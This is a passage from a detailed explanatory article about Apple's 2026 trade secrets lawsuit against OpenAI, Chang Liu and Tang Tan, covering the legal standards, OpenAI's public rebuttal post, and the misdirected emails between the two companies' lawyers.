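# OpenAI's public response calling Apple's trade secrets lawsuit careless

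## What is Apple suing OpenAI over?

*Apple Inc. v. Chang Liu et al.* is a trade secrets lawsuit that Apple filed on 10 July 2026 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Apple accuses OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of using confidential information from former Apple employees to enter the consumer device business. On 3 August, Apple asked the court to bar OpenAI from using that information while the case is pending. According to Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here*, OpenAI responded with a page on its website, "Apple is getting this wrong" ("the post"), and asked the judge on 5 August to dismiss the suit. In the post, OpenAI called the suit careless.

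### Whom Apple sued

The case number is 5:26-cv-07078 and the judge is Edward J. Davila, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026). Two of the five defendants are individuals. Chang Liu is an electrical engineer who worked on the iPhone for eight years and left for OpenAI in January 2026. Tang Yew Tan, usually called Tang Tan, is OpenAI's chief hardware officer. He spent twenty-four years at Apple, where his last position was vice president of product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch.

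The other three are the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, the public benefit corporation OpenAI Group PBC, and io Products, a hardware start-up that Tan co-founded and OpenAI later bought. Apple argues that io and OpenAI are one business, and that unless the court binds io separately, it could set up another shell company and carry on.

Apple did not name as defendants Jony Ive, its former design chief and another founder of io, or Yu-Ting "Alyssa" Peng, the Apple colleague who exchanged many of the messages in the case with Liu. Fortune's Forlini (2026) pointed out both omissions in *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage*.

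Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026), the document that sets out its allegations, contains six claims. Four are for misappropriation of trade secrets under a federal statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act, with one each against Liu, Tan, OpenAI and io. The other two are for breach of contract, against only Liu and Tan, because they are the only defendants who signed Apple's Intellectual Property Agreement. Apple requires every employee to sign this agreement, which forbids them to take documents containing proprietary information when they leave, or to use or disclose such information afterward.

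Apple says its contract claims hold even if a particular file does not meet the legal test for a trade secret, because the file is still confidential under the agreement and taking it is a breach.

### From partners to rivals

Apple and OpenAI had been working together for two years by then. In June 2024 they announced that ChatGPT would come to the iPhone, iPad and Mac, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited Apple's headquarters for the announcement. ChatGPT became available through Siri, Apple's voice assistant, late that year.

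OpenAI's hardware plans were already under way. Tan had told his bosses in late 2023 that he was leaving, and Apple, unusually, let him stay until February 2024 to manage the handover. Bloomberg's Gurman (2026), in *OpenAI engineer’s ‘LOL’ moment set stage for legal fight with Apple*, reported that by then Tan had begun working behind the scenes with Ive and Altman on a new category of AI devices that might someday challenge the iPhone, so the companies' rivalry is at least as old as their partnership.

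In May 2025, OpenAI announced that it was buying io for about $6.5 billion. It then hired on a large scale. Apple says more than four hundred of its former employees now work at OpenAI, and Gurman reported that OpenAI attracted them by offering better pay than Apple. OpenAI also lined up manufacturers that Apple already used, including Foxconn, which assembles the iPhone. OpenAI had not released a device when Apple sued. People with knowledge of the matter told Gurman that the company was working on an AI-powered replacement for the smartphone, though it might release something simpler first.

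Then the software partnership soured too. In January 2026, Apple chose Google's Gemini models to help run Siri and other AI features. ChatGPT stayed available inside Siri, but Google replaced OpenAI as Apple's main AI partner.

By May 2026 OpenAI was reportedly considering suing Apple. MacRumors' *OpenAI Considering Legal Action Against Apple Over 'Strained' Siri Partnership* relays Gurman's reporting that OpenAI had expected the ChatGPT deal to bring in billions of dollars a year in subscriptions, but that it brought in far less. OpenAI executives thought Apple had made the feature hard to find and barely advertised it, and one of them called the deal a "failure". OpenAI's options included a letter alleging breach of contract, though it still hoped to settle out of court. OpenAI apparently was not complaining about Apple's turn to other chatbots, since the deal had never been exclusive.

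In June OpenAI hired away Paul Meade, the head of Apple's smart glasses work. Apple sued the following month.

The lawsuit is legally separate from the companies' dispute over ChatGPT. Apple states in a footnote to the complaint that the ChatGPT agreement "is not at issue here", and none of the six claims depends on it. The resentment from that dispute may help explain why the companies didn't settle this quietly, but it has no bearing on whether anyone took trade secrets.

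### What Apple alleges

Apple's most detailed allegations concern Liu. Apple says he kept a company laptop when he left and discovered in February 2026 that a bug in Apple's login system still let him into its network storage. He allegedly told Peng about the bug in a message that began "LOL", and downloaded dozens of confidential files over several weeks while developing hardware for OpenAI. Apple also alleges that Peng, who was still at Apple, kept him up to date on live projects, and that he coached her for her OpenAI interview. She joined OpenAI in April.

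Apple accuses Tan of using job interviews to collect information. It says he used its internal code names to ask candidates about unreleased products and told them to bring hardware parts for "show and tell". It also says he had an internal Apple document describing the security checks on departing employees, which he and his colleagues shared with recruits before the recruits resigned.

Apple's allegations about suppliers get less attention, but they come closest to describing how OpenAI used an Apple secret in its own projects. One of Apple's partners applies its metal finishes with a multi-step process that Apple developed over many years and that the partner may not use for other customers. Apple says OpenAI and its associates got the partner to run the process for them by misleading it into thinking Apple had agreed. Apple also says OpenAI approached another supplier, whose work includes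 power and batteries, with questions only an Apple insider would know to ask.

The allegation about the four hundred hires is different because hiring people is not in itself wrong. Apple more or less concedes this, saying it is unsurprising that some of them know its secrets and objecting instead to what OpenAI does with the knowledge. In Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), Stanford Law School professor Mark Lemley said that hiring hundreds of Apple employees is not illegal in California, but that if they took confidential documents and OpenAI is using them, "that is a problem for OpenAI".

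Apple built the complaint mostly from its own devices and systems, including messages that people left on company laptops. As a result, the complaint has vivid quotations about what individuals did but much less about what happened inside OpenAI. Forlini also noticed that the allegations against Liu and Tan are highly detailed, while those against OpenAI as a whole are broader. Apple quotes Liu on getting into the storage. It also asserts that someone used one of his files in an OpenAI product, but quotes no one describing this. Apple says discovery, when each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath, will reveal much more.

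Apple says it raised its concerns with OpenAI in February and never got a reply. OpenAI first commented publicly in July, saying it had "no interest in other companies' trade secrets". On 3 August Apple widened the accusation to at least 11 more former employees, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*.

### What Apple wants

Apple is mainly asking Davila for court orders that would forbid the defendants to possess, use or disclose its trade secrets and confidential information, make them return whatever they have, and stop them from destroying evidence. It wants some of these orders immediately, through a preliminary injunction (an order that restrains a party while the court decides the case), and most of them permanently if it wins.

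Apple also wants damages, with the amount to be decided at trial. These could cover its own losses plus whatever the defendants unfairly gained, or a reasonable royalty, roughly what a licence would have cost. Apple is also asking for exemplary damages, which are meant to punish. Under the statute, as summarised in PolicyRisk's *§1836 Civil Proceedings*, a court can add up to twice the ordinary damages if the misappropriation was wilful and malicious.

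Liu's employment contract sends disputes to arbitration, outside the courts, with an exception for preliminary injunctions. The claims against him in this lawsuit therefore seek only preliminary orders, even though Apple's best evidence comes from his conduct.

### What the law requires

The legal meaning of "trade secret" is narrower than the everyday one, which covers anything a company would rather keep quiet. The United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) requires the owner to have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret. The information must also have economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily work it out by proper means. Apple lists confidentiality agreements, locked buildings, code names and need-to-know access to files among its protections. OpenAI can argue that Apple was sloppy and so did not meet the "reasonable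 measures" condition.

Misappropriation includes acquiring a trade secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that somebody obtained it by improper means. It also includes disclosing or using a secret without consent if, for example, the person knew that it came from someone with a duty to the owner to protect it. "Improper means" include theft, misrepresentation and persuading somebody else to break a duty of secrecy. Apple's allegations about the metal-finishing partner closely fit misrepresentation, and its allegations about the interviews closely fit persuading people to break a duty of secrecy. Taking a rival's product apart to see how it works is lawful, and so is arriving at the same idea independently.

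OpenAI could therefore be liable for a secret it never used in a product, so showing that its devices contain nothing of Apple's would not end the case. But what OpenAI knew, or had reason to know, matters a great deal, which is presumably why Apple emphasizes the conduct of an executive as senior as Tan.

Even if Apple is right, it cannot use *18 U.S.C. § 1836. Civil proceedings* to get its engineers back. Under the statute, a judge may prohibit actual or threatened misappropriation, but may not stop a person from taking a job. Any conditions on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely on what the person knows.

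OpenAI's request of 5 August was a motion to dismiss, which tests the complaint rather than the evidence. The judge takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and decides whether they add up to a valid claim, so a defendant's competing version of events, however convincing, is mostly irrelevant at this stage. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), the claim must be plausible, which means more than a sheer possibility that the defendant broke the law, but not necessarily probable. A bare conclusion such as "OpenAI stole our secrets" would not be enough without facts to support it.

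Apple's request for a preliminary injunction is a much more demanding test for Apple, because now the judge does look at evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008) is the leading case, and a court following it weighs four things:

- whether the plaintiff is likely to win in the end;
- whether it is likely to suffer irreparable harm (roughly, harm that money cannot make good later) without the order;
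- whether the balance of hardship between the two sides favours it;
- whether the order would be in the public interest.

The Court required irreparable harm to be likely, not just possible, and called such an injunction "an extraordinary remedy". In *Winter*, which was about Navy sonar and whales, the Court lifted limits on the Navy's training without deciding whether the environmental groups would win, because it found that the need to train sailors outweighed even a likely injury to the animals. In October 2026 Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026).

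An invented example may help to keep these apart. A violin workshop has a varnish recipe that competitors would love to have, and keeps it in a locked drawer. That is a trade secret; if the owner had taped the recipe to the shop window, it would not be. An employee secretly photographs the recipe and takes the picture to a rival workshop that knows how he got it. That is misappropriation, even if the rival never mixes a drop. (If the rival had bought one of the violins and analysed the varnish in a laboratory, it would have done nothing wrong.)

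The workshop sues, and the rival moves to dismiss, insisting that there was no photograph. The motion fails because the judge has to assume at this stage that there was one. The workshop then asks for a preliminary injunction to stop the rival from selling violins with that varnish before the trial. To get it, the workshop needs evidence that the photograph probably exists and a reason why it can't wait and collect damages afterwards. If it has neither, the lawsuit continues and the rival keeps selling the violins.

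## What did OpenAI publish on 3 August 2026?

OpenAI published *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026) on its own website and listed the author as "OpenAI". It was a web post rather than a court filing, so it had no legal effect on the case. The post consists of six short paragraphs, a little over four hundred words in total, followed by a much longer collection of private correspondence. When Fortune asked for comment, a spokesperson only pointed to the post, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI fires back at Apple, publishing private emails to counter trade-secret claims*.

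The correspondence comes in two batches. The first contains iMessages Liu exchanged with Apple employees between 22 January, his last day at Apple, and 5 March. OpenAI redacted the other people's names and Apple's confidential information. The second contains five emails from 23 to 25 February between Gabriel Gross, a lawyer at a firm that represents Apple; Che Chang, OpenAI's general counsel (its top in-house lawyer); and an in-house lawyer at Apple. A letter Gross attached to his first email appears only as a file name.

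In its introductions to the batches, OpenAI said they showed Apple employees asking Liu for help and Gross emailing Che Chang by mistake. *OpenAI Responds to Apple’s Lawsuit and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a post on the Apple blog Daring Fireball, pointed out that Apple had already included the text of two of the emails in its own court filing that day.

### What OpenAI claimed

OpenAI opened by calling Apple "one of the greatest companies of all time", with a reputation for obsessing over small details, and regretted that the lawsuit doesn't live up to it. It then made these factual claims, in this order:

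1. Apple said OpenAI had ignored its approach in February. In fact Apple's outside lawyers had emailed the wrong person after confusing two Asian last names, and Apple admitted this only after OpenAI pointed it out.
2. Apple said it had had a discussion with OpenAI's general counsel. That discussion never happened, and Apple now concedes this.
3. Apple did not raise the specific allegations in February. It told OpenAI it was "resolving any issues", and OpenAI then heard nothing for five months.
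4. Apple employees contacted Liu after he left and asked him to help locate the information that Apple accuses him of accessing. Apple has only now admitted this.
5. Former Apple employees commonly keep "residual access" to its files, because Apple fails to manage access properly when people leave. They may not want the files or even know about them.
6. Tan has always made clear to his team that OpenAI does not want, and must not use, other companies' confidential information.
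7. OpenAI took the lawsuit seriously and offered to work with Apple to resolve it. Apple instead changed its story and made vague accusations about other former employees.
8. Apple's request for an injunction rests on false information, and is unnecessary because OpenAI neither has nor wants Apple's trade secrets.

The offer to work with Apple presumably refers to talks between the two sides' lawyers in July. After suing, Apple wrote that it would seek an injunction unless OpenAI agreed to five demands. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple moves for preliminary injunction in OpenAI trade secrets lawsuit*, OpenAI agreed to stop accessing Apple's confidential information, to stop using or disclosing it, and to preserve evidence. The two sides could not agree on the other two demands, forensic inspections of devices and accounts and a search of OpenAI's systems for Apple's information.

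Daring Fireball quoted at length from a 20 July email by Patrick Curran, an outside lawyer for OpenAI. Curran objected that Apple had not identified the trade secrets it was suing over and seemed to want hundreds of OpenAI employees to fill in questionnaires. He wrote that OpenAI would like to settle the matter amicably but was ready to "tell the world what really happened here" if Apple sought an injunction. He may have meant only in court papers. Apple sought an injunction two weeks later, and OpenAI published its response the same evening.

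The "vague accusations" are Apple's new allegations about 11 more former employees. Apple alleged, for example, that one took screenshots of confidential documents about an unannounced product before interviewing at OpenAI, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Asks Judge to Dismiss Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026).

OpenAI's response left out most of Apple's concrete allegations, though four hundred words could not have answered the whole 41-page complaint. It did not mention the laptop that Apple says Liu kept, the login bug, Peng, or Apple's suppliers. It defended Tan's general attitude to confidential information without discussing the job interviews or the "show and tell".

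### "Careless, aggressive and oddly personal"

OpenAI used these words once, in its opening paragraph, and never explained them.

"Careless" is the easiest to explain. Just after praising Apple's attention to detail, OpenAI said that Apple's lawyers had mixed up two surnames and that Apple had reported a conversation that never took place. The charge is specific and OpenAI gave evidence for it, but it concerns how Apple contacted OpenAI in February, not whether anyone took Apple's files. OpenAI's complaint about residual access also suggests carelessness, but by Apple's IT department rather than in its lawsuit. In the motion to dismiss, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that Apple had sued "without adequate investigation", as Claims Journal's *OpenAI Asks Judge to Toss Apple’s Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026) reported, and this is probably what "careless" meant about the lawsuit as a whole.

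The post offers less support for "aggressive", which would describe most lawsuits. OpenAI did complain that Apple sued after five months of silence, then asked for an injunction it didn't need and accused still more people. OpenAI may also have had Apple's language in mind. In its complaint, quoted by Fortune (2026), Apple accused OpenAI of stealing its secrets "at every level" and called OpenAI's hardware business "rotten to its core". OpenAI didn't mention either phrase in the post, but two days later its lawyers used the second one against Apple in the motion to dismiss.

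The six-paragraph post does not explain what OpenAI meant by "oddly personal". The phrase most likely refers to Apple's decision to sue two individuals and put their names first. Apple's complaint (2026) begins, "Apple brings this action against Chang Liu and Tang Yew Tan". OpenAI defended both men by name and reminded readers that Tan had worked at Apple for more than 24 years. The phrase could also have meant that Apple was acting out of resentment at losing so many engineers. OpenAI made a version of that argument in the motion to dismiss, but not in the post.

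If OpenAI was objecting to the choice of defendants, "personal" is fair but "oddly" is not. Apple could not have brought its contract claims against anyone else, since no other defendant had signed its employee agreement. Apple was also not the first company to sue Tan in 2026. In March the hardware start-up iyO, which was already suing OpenAI and io over their branding, added trade secret claims and named Tan as a defendant, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI responds to Apple’s trade secret theft lawsuit* (2026). iyO alleges that one of its former engineers downloaded confidential files and gave them to Tan, which OpenAI also disputes.

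### A reply within hours

Apple requested a preliminary injunction on Monday, 3 August, according to the court papers, JURIST's *Apple files motion for preliminary injunction against OpenAI in trade secrets case* and the legal newspaper Daily Journal (2026). Some other reports give different dates. OpenAI published its post a few hours after the filing, late on Monday evening, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Posts Public Rebuttal to Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit*.

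OpenAI filed its motion to dismiss late on Wednesday, 5 August, and added a link to it in the post on Thursday. For about two days, the post was the only detailed answer from OpenAI that the public could read. The 31-page motion repeats several of the post's claims, including the one about the surnames. Axios reported that OpenAI formally responded to the injunction request on 31 August, four weeks after the post.

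This timing explains why OpenAI wrote that Apple "now" admits one thing, "now" concedes another and "only now" admits a third. OpenAI was referring to a filing Apple had made that day, so anyone who had read only the July complaint would not have understood the references.

It may also explain why OpenAI's longest paragraph is about a few emails from February. As Raconteur noted, a court deciding on an injunction considers how urgent the harm is, and OpenAI could weaken Apple's case on that point without disproving any theft. Apple had told the court that OpenAI was embedding stolen knowledge in its hardware with "every day that passes". If so, OpenAI could ask why Apple had waited five months. That is a sensible argument to make to a judge, but judges decide motions on the papers the parties file, so OpenAI presumably wrote the post for the public.

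### From "no interest" to "do not have"

OpenAI's denials became stronger over the summer. On 10 July, a few hours after Apple sued, OpenAI's director of strategic communications, Drew Pusateri, wrote on X that the company had "no interest in other companies' trade secrets". On 13 July Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was still reviewing the lawsuit. The next day OpenAI told Bloomberg that it took the allegations seriously but was "not aware of any evidence that this complaint has merit" (quoted in 9to5Mac's *OpenAI says it has seen no evidence supporting Apple’s trade secret theft*).

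In an interview later that month, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, again used the phrase "no interest" and added that the company was "plenty innovative", according to MacRumors' *OpenAI President on Apple Lawsuit* (2026). On 3 August, OpenAI wrote, "we do not have, nor want, any of their trade secrets". Daring Fireball immediately noticed the change in wording.

If your ladder went missing and you asked your neighbour about it, he could say that he has no interest in other people's ladders, that he isn't aware of any evidence that your complaint has merit, or that he doesn't have your ladder. You could settle only the last claim by looking in his shed.

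"Do not have" is a stronger claim than "no interest" or "not aware of any evidence", because a single Apple trade secret on an OpenAI server would make it false, whatever the company's managers knew or wanted. OpenAI could have "no interest" in Apple's trade secrets even if an engineer had brought Apple's files along without telling anyone. Four days into the case, OpenAI said it was "not aware of any evidence", which would be true even if nobody had looked. The rest of that statement defended people's freedom to work where they choose, which, as 9to5Mac observed, Apple had not challenged.

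That is a big promise for a company with more than four hundred former Apple employees. To be sure of it, OpenAI would have had to search its systems, and it and Apple had failed to agree on demands that included a search. OpenAI did not say in the post whether it had done its own search.

OpenAI's wording left it some room. Because "trade secret" has a narrow legal meaning, OpenAI could hold confidential Apple files and still argue that none of them qualifies. "We" might cover the company but not what its employees keep in their personal accounts. In the same post, OpenAI wrote that people who leave Apple can still have access to Apple's files without knowing it. "Do not have" is also in the present tense, so a company that improperly acquired a secret in April and deleted it in July could truthfully say the same in August, and could still be liable.

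### Earlier posts about lawsuits

OpenAI had answered lawsuits this way before, most often those brought by Elon Musk, one of its co-founders. In March 2024, in a post signed by Brockman, Sam Altman and three others, OpenAI (2024) published extracts from Musk's old emails, announced that it would seek to dismiss all his claims, and said it was "sad that it's come to this". Late that year Musk asked a federal court to block OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company, and in December OpenAI responded with more emails and messages, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Musk Backed For-Profit Plan Before Trying to Stop It* (2024). The December response is the closest parallel to the Apple post, and both compliment the opponent. OpenAI (2024) expressed "great respect for Elon's accomplishments" just after telling him that "You can't sue your way to AGI" (artificial general intelligence).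 OpenAI later treated Musk more harshly than it treated Apple. In the unsigned *The truth Elon left out* (2026), it accused him of harassment and of cherry-picking from private notes, and its web page about him now begins with his "jealousy".

OpenAI at first responded more mildly to the New York Times, which had sued over the use of its articles to train AI models. In January 2024 OpenAI (2024) called that suit "without merit" and complained, as it later would about Apple, that the other side had sued without warning. But it published no private correspondence and ended by praising the newspaper's history. Its tone has since hardened, and OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* accuses the Times of seeking "an undeserved payday". The Apple post differs from all of these because it includes messages, only a few months old, between an OpenAI engineer and employees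 of Apple, which was suing him. The Musk emails were mostly years old, and OpenAI's founders had written or received them.

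## Did Apple's lawyers write to the wrong person in February?

Gabriel Gross, Apple's outside lawyer, sent three emails to OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, in February, and only the second was meant for someone else. OpenAI is right that the mix-up happened and that Apple left it out of its complaint. But the mix-up doesn't explain why Chang never answered the first email, in which Gross greeted him by name and raised Apple's concerns about former employees.

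(Che Chang is not Chang Liu, the engineer Apple is suing. Liu's given name happens to be Chang, and he plays no part in these emails.)

### Three days of emails

OpenAI published five emails, all with the subject line "Former Apple Employees at OpenAI Retaining Non-public, Confidential, and Proprietary Information". It redacted the addresses but left the times:

1. Monday 23 February, 5:53 pm. Gross, a partner at the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges, asks Chang to read an attached letter and say when he is free to discuss it.
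2. Monday, 6:06 pm. Gross thanks Chang for "your phone call just now" and for offering to cooperate so quickly. He says he will be in touch after speaking to Apple, and that he forgot to include three attachments with his letter.
3. Monday, 8:04 pm. Chang writes to two of Apple's in-house lawyers that "this guy from Weil" is lying about having spoken to him. He asks whether Gross really represents Apple and, if so, whether Apple has another lawyer it can use.
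4. Tuesday 24 February, 11:22 am. Gross apologises to Chang. He explains that the second email was for a Mr Wang, "one of the former Apple employees at issue", and that he had replied to the wrong email chain.
5. Wednesday 25 February, 8:45 pm. An in-house lawyer at Apple confirms to Chang that Weil represents the company, refers to "the miscommunication", and tells him to send any more questions to Weil.

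There was a phone call, but it came from Wang. Gross had emailed both Wang and Chang that evening, and Wang promptly called him. Gross then sent his thank-you note to Chang by mistake, thirteen minutes after first emailing Chang.

To Chang it must have looked much worse. A lawyer he had never heard of had put in writing that OpenAI's general counsel had phoned him and promised to cooperate. The technology columnist M.G. Siegler wondered in *OpenAI Shows Some Receipts* whether Chang made such a big deal of this because doing so might help OpenAI in a later legal dispute, though he admitted that this theory might be too clever. Chang's email, which he sent within two hours, reads more like ordinary anger.

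Chang's complaint had the same subject line as Gross's emails, so he had at least seen that Apple's lawyer was writing about former Apple employees who had kept confidential information. He asked Apple about the lawyer, not about the employees.

The published correspondence stops there. According to 9to5Mac's *How an email mistake derailed talks between Apple and OpenAI*, which summarises an NBC News report, OpenAI said it had no record of Apple's lawyers contacting it again until the day Apple sued. Chang never told Gross when he was free to talk.

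### What Apple told the court

Apple left all of this out of its complaint. It wrote that in February, with its investigation "in its early stages", it had told OpenAI it was concerned that confidential information could be making its way into OpenAI's business. Apple said it had asked OpenAI to discuss its precautions, investigate, and fix any problems. It wrote that "OpenAI never responded", so Apple had to investigate further.

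This was incomplete at best. Chang had written to Apple the same evening, even if he ignored its concerns, and one of Apple's lawyers had replied. Apple's legal team must also have known about the mix-up, because Gross, who had apologised for it, is the first lawyer named on the complaint.

NBC News reported the mix-up within a week of the lawsuit, after reviewing the emails. In *Apple's Email Found OpenAI Well*, Siegler guessed that OpenAI had supplied the emails. He found it odd that Apple had claimed to receive no response, but expected Apple to argue that OpenAI had never responded to the actual issue.

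Apple argued roughly that on 3 August, in its motion for a preliminary injunction. Washington Examiner's *Apple admits to accidentally emailing wrong person at OpenAI* (2026) quotes the passage. Apple now said that its lawyer had sent the second email by mistake and a third to clarify, and that "OpenAI failed to respond to Apple's outside counsel regarding any of these three emails". It acknowledged that OpenAI had asked Apple's in-house team whether Gross represented the company, but said that once Apple confirmed this, OpenAI "again never responded".

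This version is much more careful. It replaces "never responded" with "failed to respond to Apple's outside counsel", which fits the emails OpenAI published. Apple still described Chang's message rather mildly, as a request for confirmation. Chang had also called Apple's lawyer, Gross, a liar and asked for a different one, but the quoted passage does not mention this, and Apple kept Gross on.

OpenAI was itself careless about dates. It wrote in August that Apple "now" conceded there had been no discussion with its general counsel, but Gross had conceded this in writing on 24 February, about seventeen hours after his mistake. In August, Apple admitted the error to the court. OpenAI can fairly say that Apple did so only after OpenAI's account had become public.

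### Which email went astray?

OpenAI wrote that Apple's outside lawyers "emailed the wrong person after confusing two Asian last names". That sentence directly follows one about Apple's claim that it contacted OpenAI in February, so a reader would naturally conclude that Apple's original letter went to the wrong person.

John Gruber, who writes Daring Fireball, pointed out that the original letter went to Chang, who never answered Apple's lawyer. He considered the misdirected thank-you note irrelevant and couldn't see why OpenAI kept bringing it up.

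The emails mostly support him. Gross began the first one "Dear Mr. Chang", and a company's general counsel is an obvious person to contact about the conduct of several employees. The next day Gross referred to it as "my email and letter from yesterday" and apologised only for the email that followed it. He also said he had emailed Wang separately. The attachments fit this account too. In the second email Gross apologised for leaving out three attachments, but the first email to Chang lists three exhibits, so presumably they were missing from the email to Wang.

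The letter attached to the first email is labeled a "letter to" Wang in its file name, with his first name redacted. Siegler thinks Gross wanted to discuss Wang's situation with Chang and enclosed a copy of what he had sent Wang, as lawyers often do. Or Gross may have written two letters that day and attached the wrong one. Either way, the file name suggests that the letter was addressed to Wang, but it doesn't show that the email was.

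It matters which explanation is right because Apple told the court that it had asked OpenAI to investigate and put things right. The first email asks Chang only to read the letter and arrange a conversation, so Apple must have made those requests, if it made them at all, in the attached letter. They would be strange requests to make of an individual employee. If Gross wrote the letter for Wang alone, and Chang received nothing else, Apple may never have sent them to OpenAI. The letter would probably settle this, but OpenAI published only its file name.

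OpenAI's phrase "two Asian last names" accurately describes Chang and Wang. It is less certain whether Gross confused the names or just the email chains. He blamed the chain, but he also addressed the second email to "Mr. Chang" when he meant it for Wang. This suggests that he either had the wrong name in mind or copied the greeting from the message above. In Daring Fireball's *Lawyer for Apple Mixed Up Two OpenAI Employees' Names* (2026), Gruber called it slightly embarrassing to confuse two rhyming surnames. OpenAI's phrase draws attention to the men's ethnicity, but nothing in the emails shows that ethnicity had anything to do with the mistake.

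### "Resolving any issues"

OpenAI also said that Apple "in fact told us that they were 'resolving any issues'". The last three words come from Gross's apology of 24 February, in which he wrote that Wang had called him and "offered to cooperate with Apple in resolving any issues". Gross was describing Wang's offer to help with work still to be done, not the state of Apple's investigation.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told NBC News that Chang did not reply because this email led him to believe the issue had been resolved. It isn't absurd for Chang to have thought Wang's case was in hand. Gross had just told him that Wang was cooperating, and did not repeat his request for a conversation.

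But Gross had also called Wang "one of" the former employees at issue, under a subject line that referred to employees in the plural. Someone reading his emails could reasonably have stopped worrying about Wang, but not concluded that the concerns about the other employees were resolved.

In the email of 25 February, Apple's in-house lawyer told Chang that Weil was Apple's counsel "on this matter" and invited further questions, which would be odd if the matter were closed. Gruber thought Pusateri's explanation made no sense. Siegler was milder, calling it "a bit misleading" to present Gross's phrase as Apple closing the matter entirely.

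This is the hardest of OpenAI's claims about February to defend. Chang may honestly have misread the email in February, but by August OpenAI had the text and still left Wang out of the sentence. The emails were further down the same page, so OpenAI was hardly hiding them, but its summary was reported without them. Fortune's *OpenAI fires back at Apple* (2026) reported OpenAI's assertion that Apple had told it only that it was "resolving any issues".

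### What had Apple raised?

OpenAI's remaining claim is that Apple never raised the lawsuit's specific allegations in February. This is probably true of most of them. The text of the five emails does not mention Liu, Tang Tan, job interviews or suppliers. The only former employee Gross named there was Wang, whom Apple did not sue. Siegler thought it weird that Apple used an exchange about Wang to introduce a lawsuit against other people.

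Apple could hardly have raised some of the allegations in February, because the events behind them hadn't happened yet. Apple says that Liu accessed its network storage from about 9 February until 27 April, and that Peng did not leave for OpenAI until 16 April.

Apple probably did not know about Liu's downloads when Gross wrote to Chang. Apple says it moved to cut off Liu's access as soon as it learned of the breach, and if it had known in February, it presumably would not have left him with access for another two months. This also helps explain why Apple did not sue until the summer. In July, Siegler thought it "sort of wild" that Apple would know about Liu's access in February and wait that long.

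Still, OpenAI can't say that Apple raised nothing, because Apple told Chang in the subject line alone that former Apple employees at OpenAI were keeping confidential information. Apple later made the same kind of accusation against Liu and, as Law360 reported, against the others it added in August. Apple also never needed to show that it laid out its whole case in February, since its complaint claimed only that it had raised a concern, early in an investigation, that its information "could be" reaching OpenAI.

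The three exhibits Gross sent with the letter may have been much more specific. According to 9to5Mac's summary of the NBC report, they supported Apple's accusation. They could have named other employees or listed particular files, or dealt only with Wang. OpenAI has had them since February, and if they contain nothing about Liu or Tan, publishing them would have been the simplest way to prove its point. OpenAI may have had good reasons not to, such as Wang's privacy or Apple's confidentiality, although it did publish dozens of Liu's messages with the sensitive parts blacked out.

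The letter's contents also matter legally, because OpenAI's liability depends partly on what it had reason to know. A warning to its general counsel could help Apple on that point, at least for the people and files mentioned in the warning. A letter about Wang would do much less to show that OpenAI knew about Liu. Showing that the February letter was vague could therefore help OpenAI's legal defense, as well as make Apple look unreasonable.

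### Why five months of silence matters

Apple sued four and a half months after the last February email and asked for the injunction about three and a half weeks later. A delay like that makes it harder to argue that the harm is urgent. If Apple thought its secrets were leaking into a rival's products, it could have sent Chang another email in March or gone to court sooner.

In the part of its motion quoted by Washington Examiner, Apple said that OpenAI had not answered, so it kept investigating and found the conduct described in the complaint. That explanation is reasonable but incomplete. A company that sues on a suspicion risks having its case thrown out, and the delay is shorter if counted from Liu's last alleged download on 27 April, about ten weeks before the lawsuit. Apple also spent part of July negotiating with OpenAI over how to avoid an injunction.

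But OpenAI's silence doesn't explain why Apple didn't write again. Apple could have done so while it investigated, and after Gross's blunder it had more reason than usual to make sure Chang understood the matter was still open. Apple may have preferred to investigate quietly so that nobody had time to delete anything, but that isn't the explanation it gave. Chang could have cleared things up just as easily by asking which employees Gross meant.

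The gap did not seem to trouble Judge Davila much, since by October, as Claims Journal reported, he was leaning towards an injunction.

The five-month gap may cast doubt on how urgently Apple needed the court's help, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI's employees took trade secrets. Stanford Law School's *Apple Made 1 Small Mistake in Its Massive Lawsuit Against OpenAI* summarises remarks that Stanford law professor Mark Lemley made to Inc. magazine about the mix-up. He called the error embarrassing but unlikely to affect the case much, and said such factual questions belong in discovery and are no basis for dismissing a lawsuit. He added that letters between the lawyers would not be admissible in court, although by 3 August Apple had submitted two of the emails to the judge.

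## Do the published messages answer the accusation against Chang Liu?

The published messages answer only a small part of the accusation. In them, Liu helps former colleagues recover files from his personal iCloud account and answers questions about his old work. Apple accuses him of downloading files from a different storage system, and says he was still doing it on 27 April, more than seven weeks after the last published message.

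### What Apple says Liu did

Liu resigned on Thursday 22 January 2026 and told Apple he would start at OpenAI the following Tuesday. In its complaint, Apple says he ignored its attempts to schedule an exit interview, have him sign a confidentiality reminder and confirm he had handed in his devices. He allegedly kept at least one laptop. Within hours of leaving, he told Peng, who still worked at Apple, "I still have another computer". Apple says he planned to use it to look at confidential information and discuss it with her that evening. Within weeks, Apple says, he had also used Peng's work computer.

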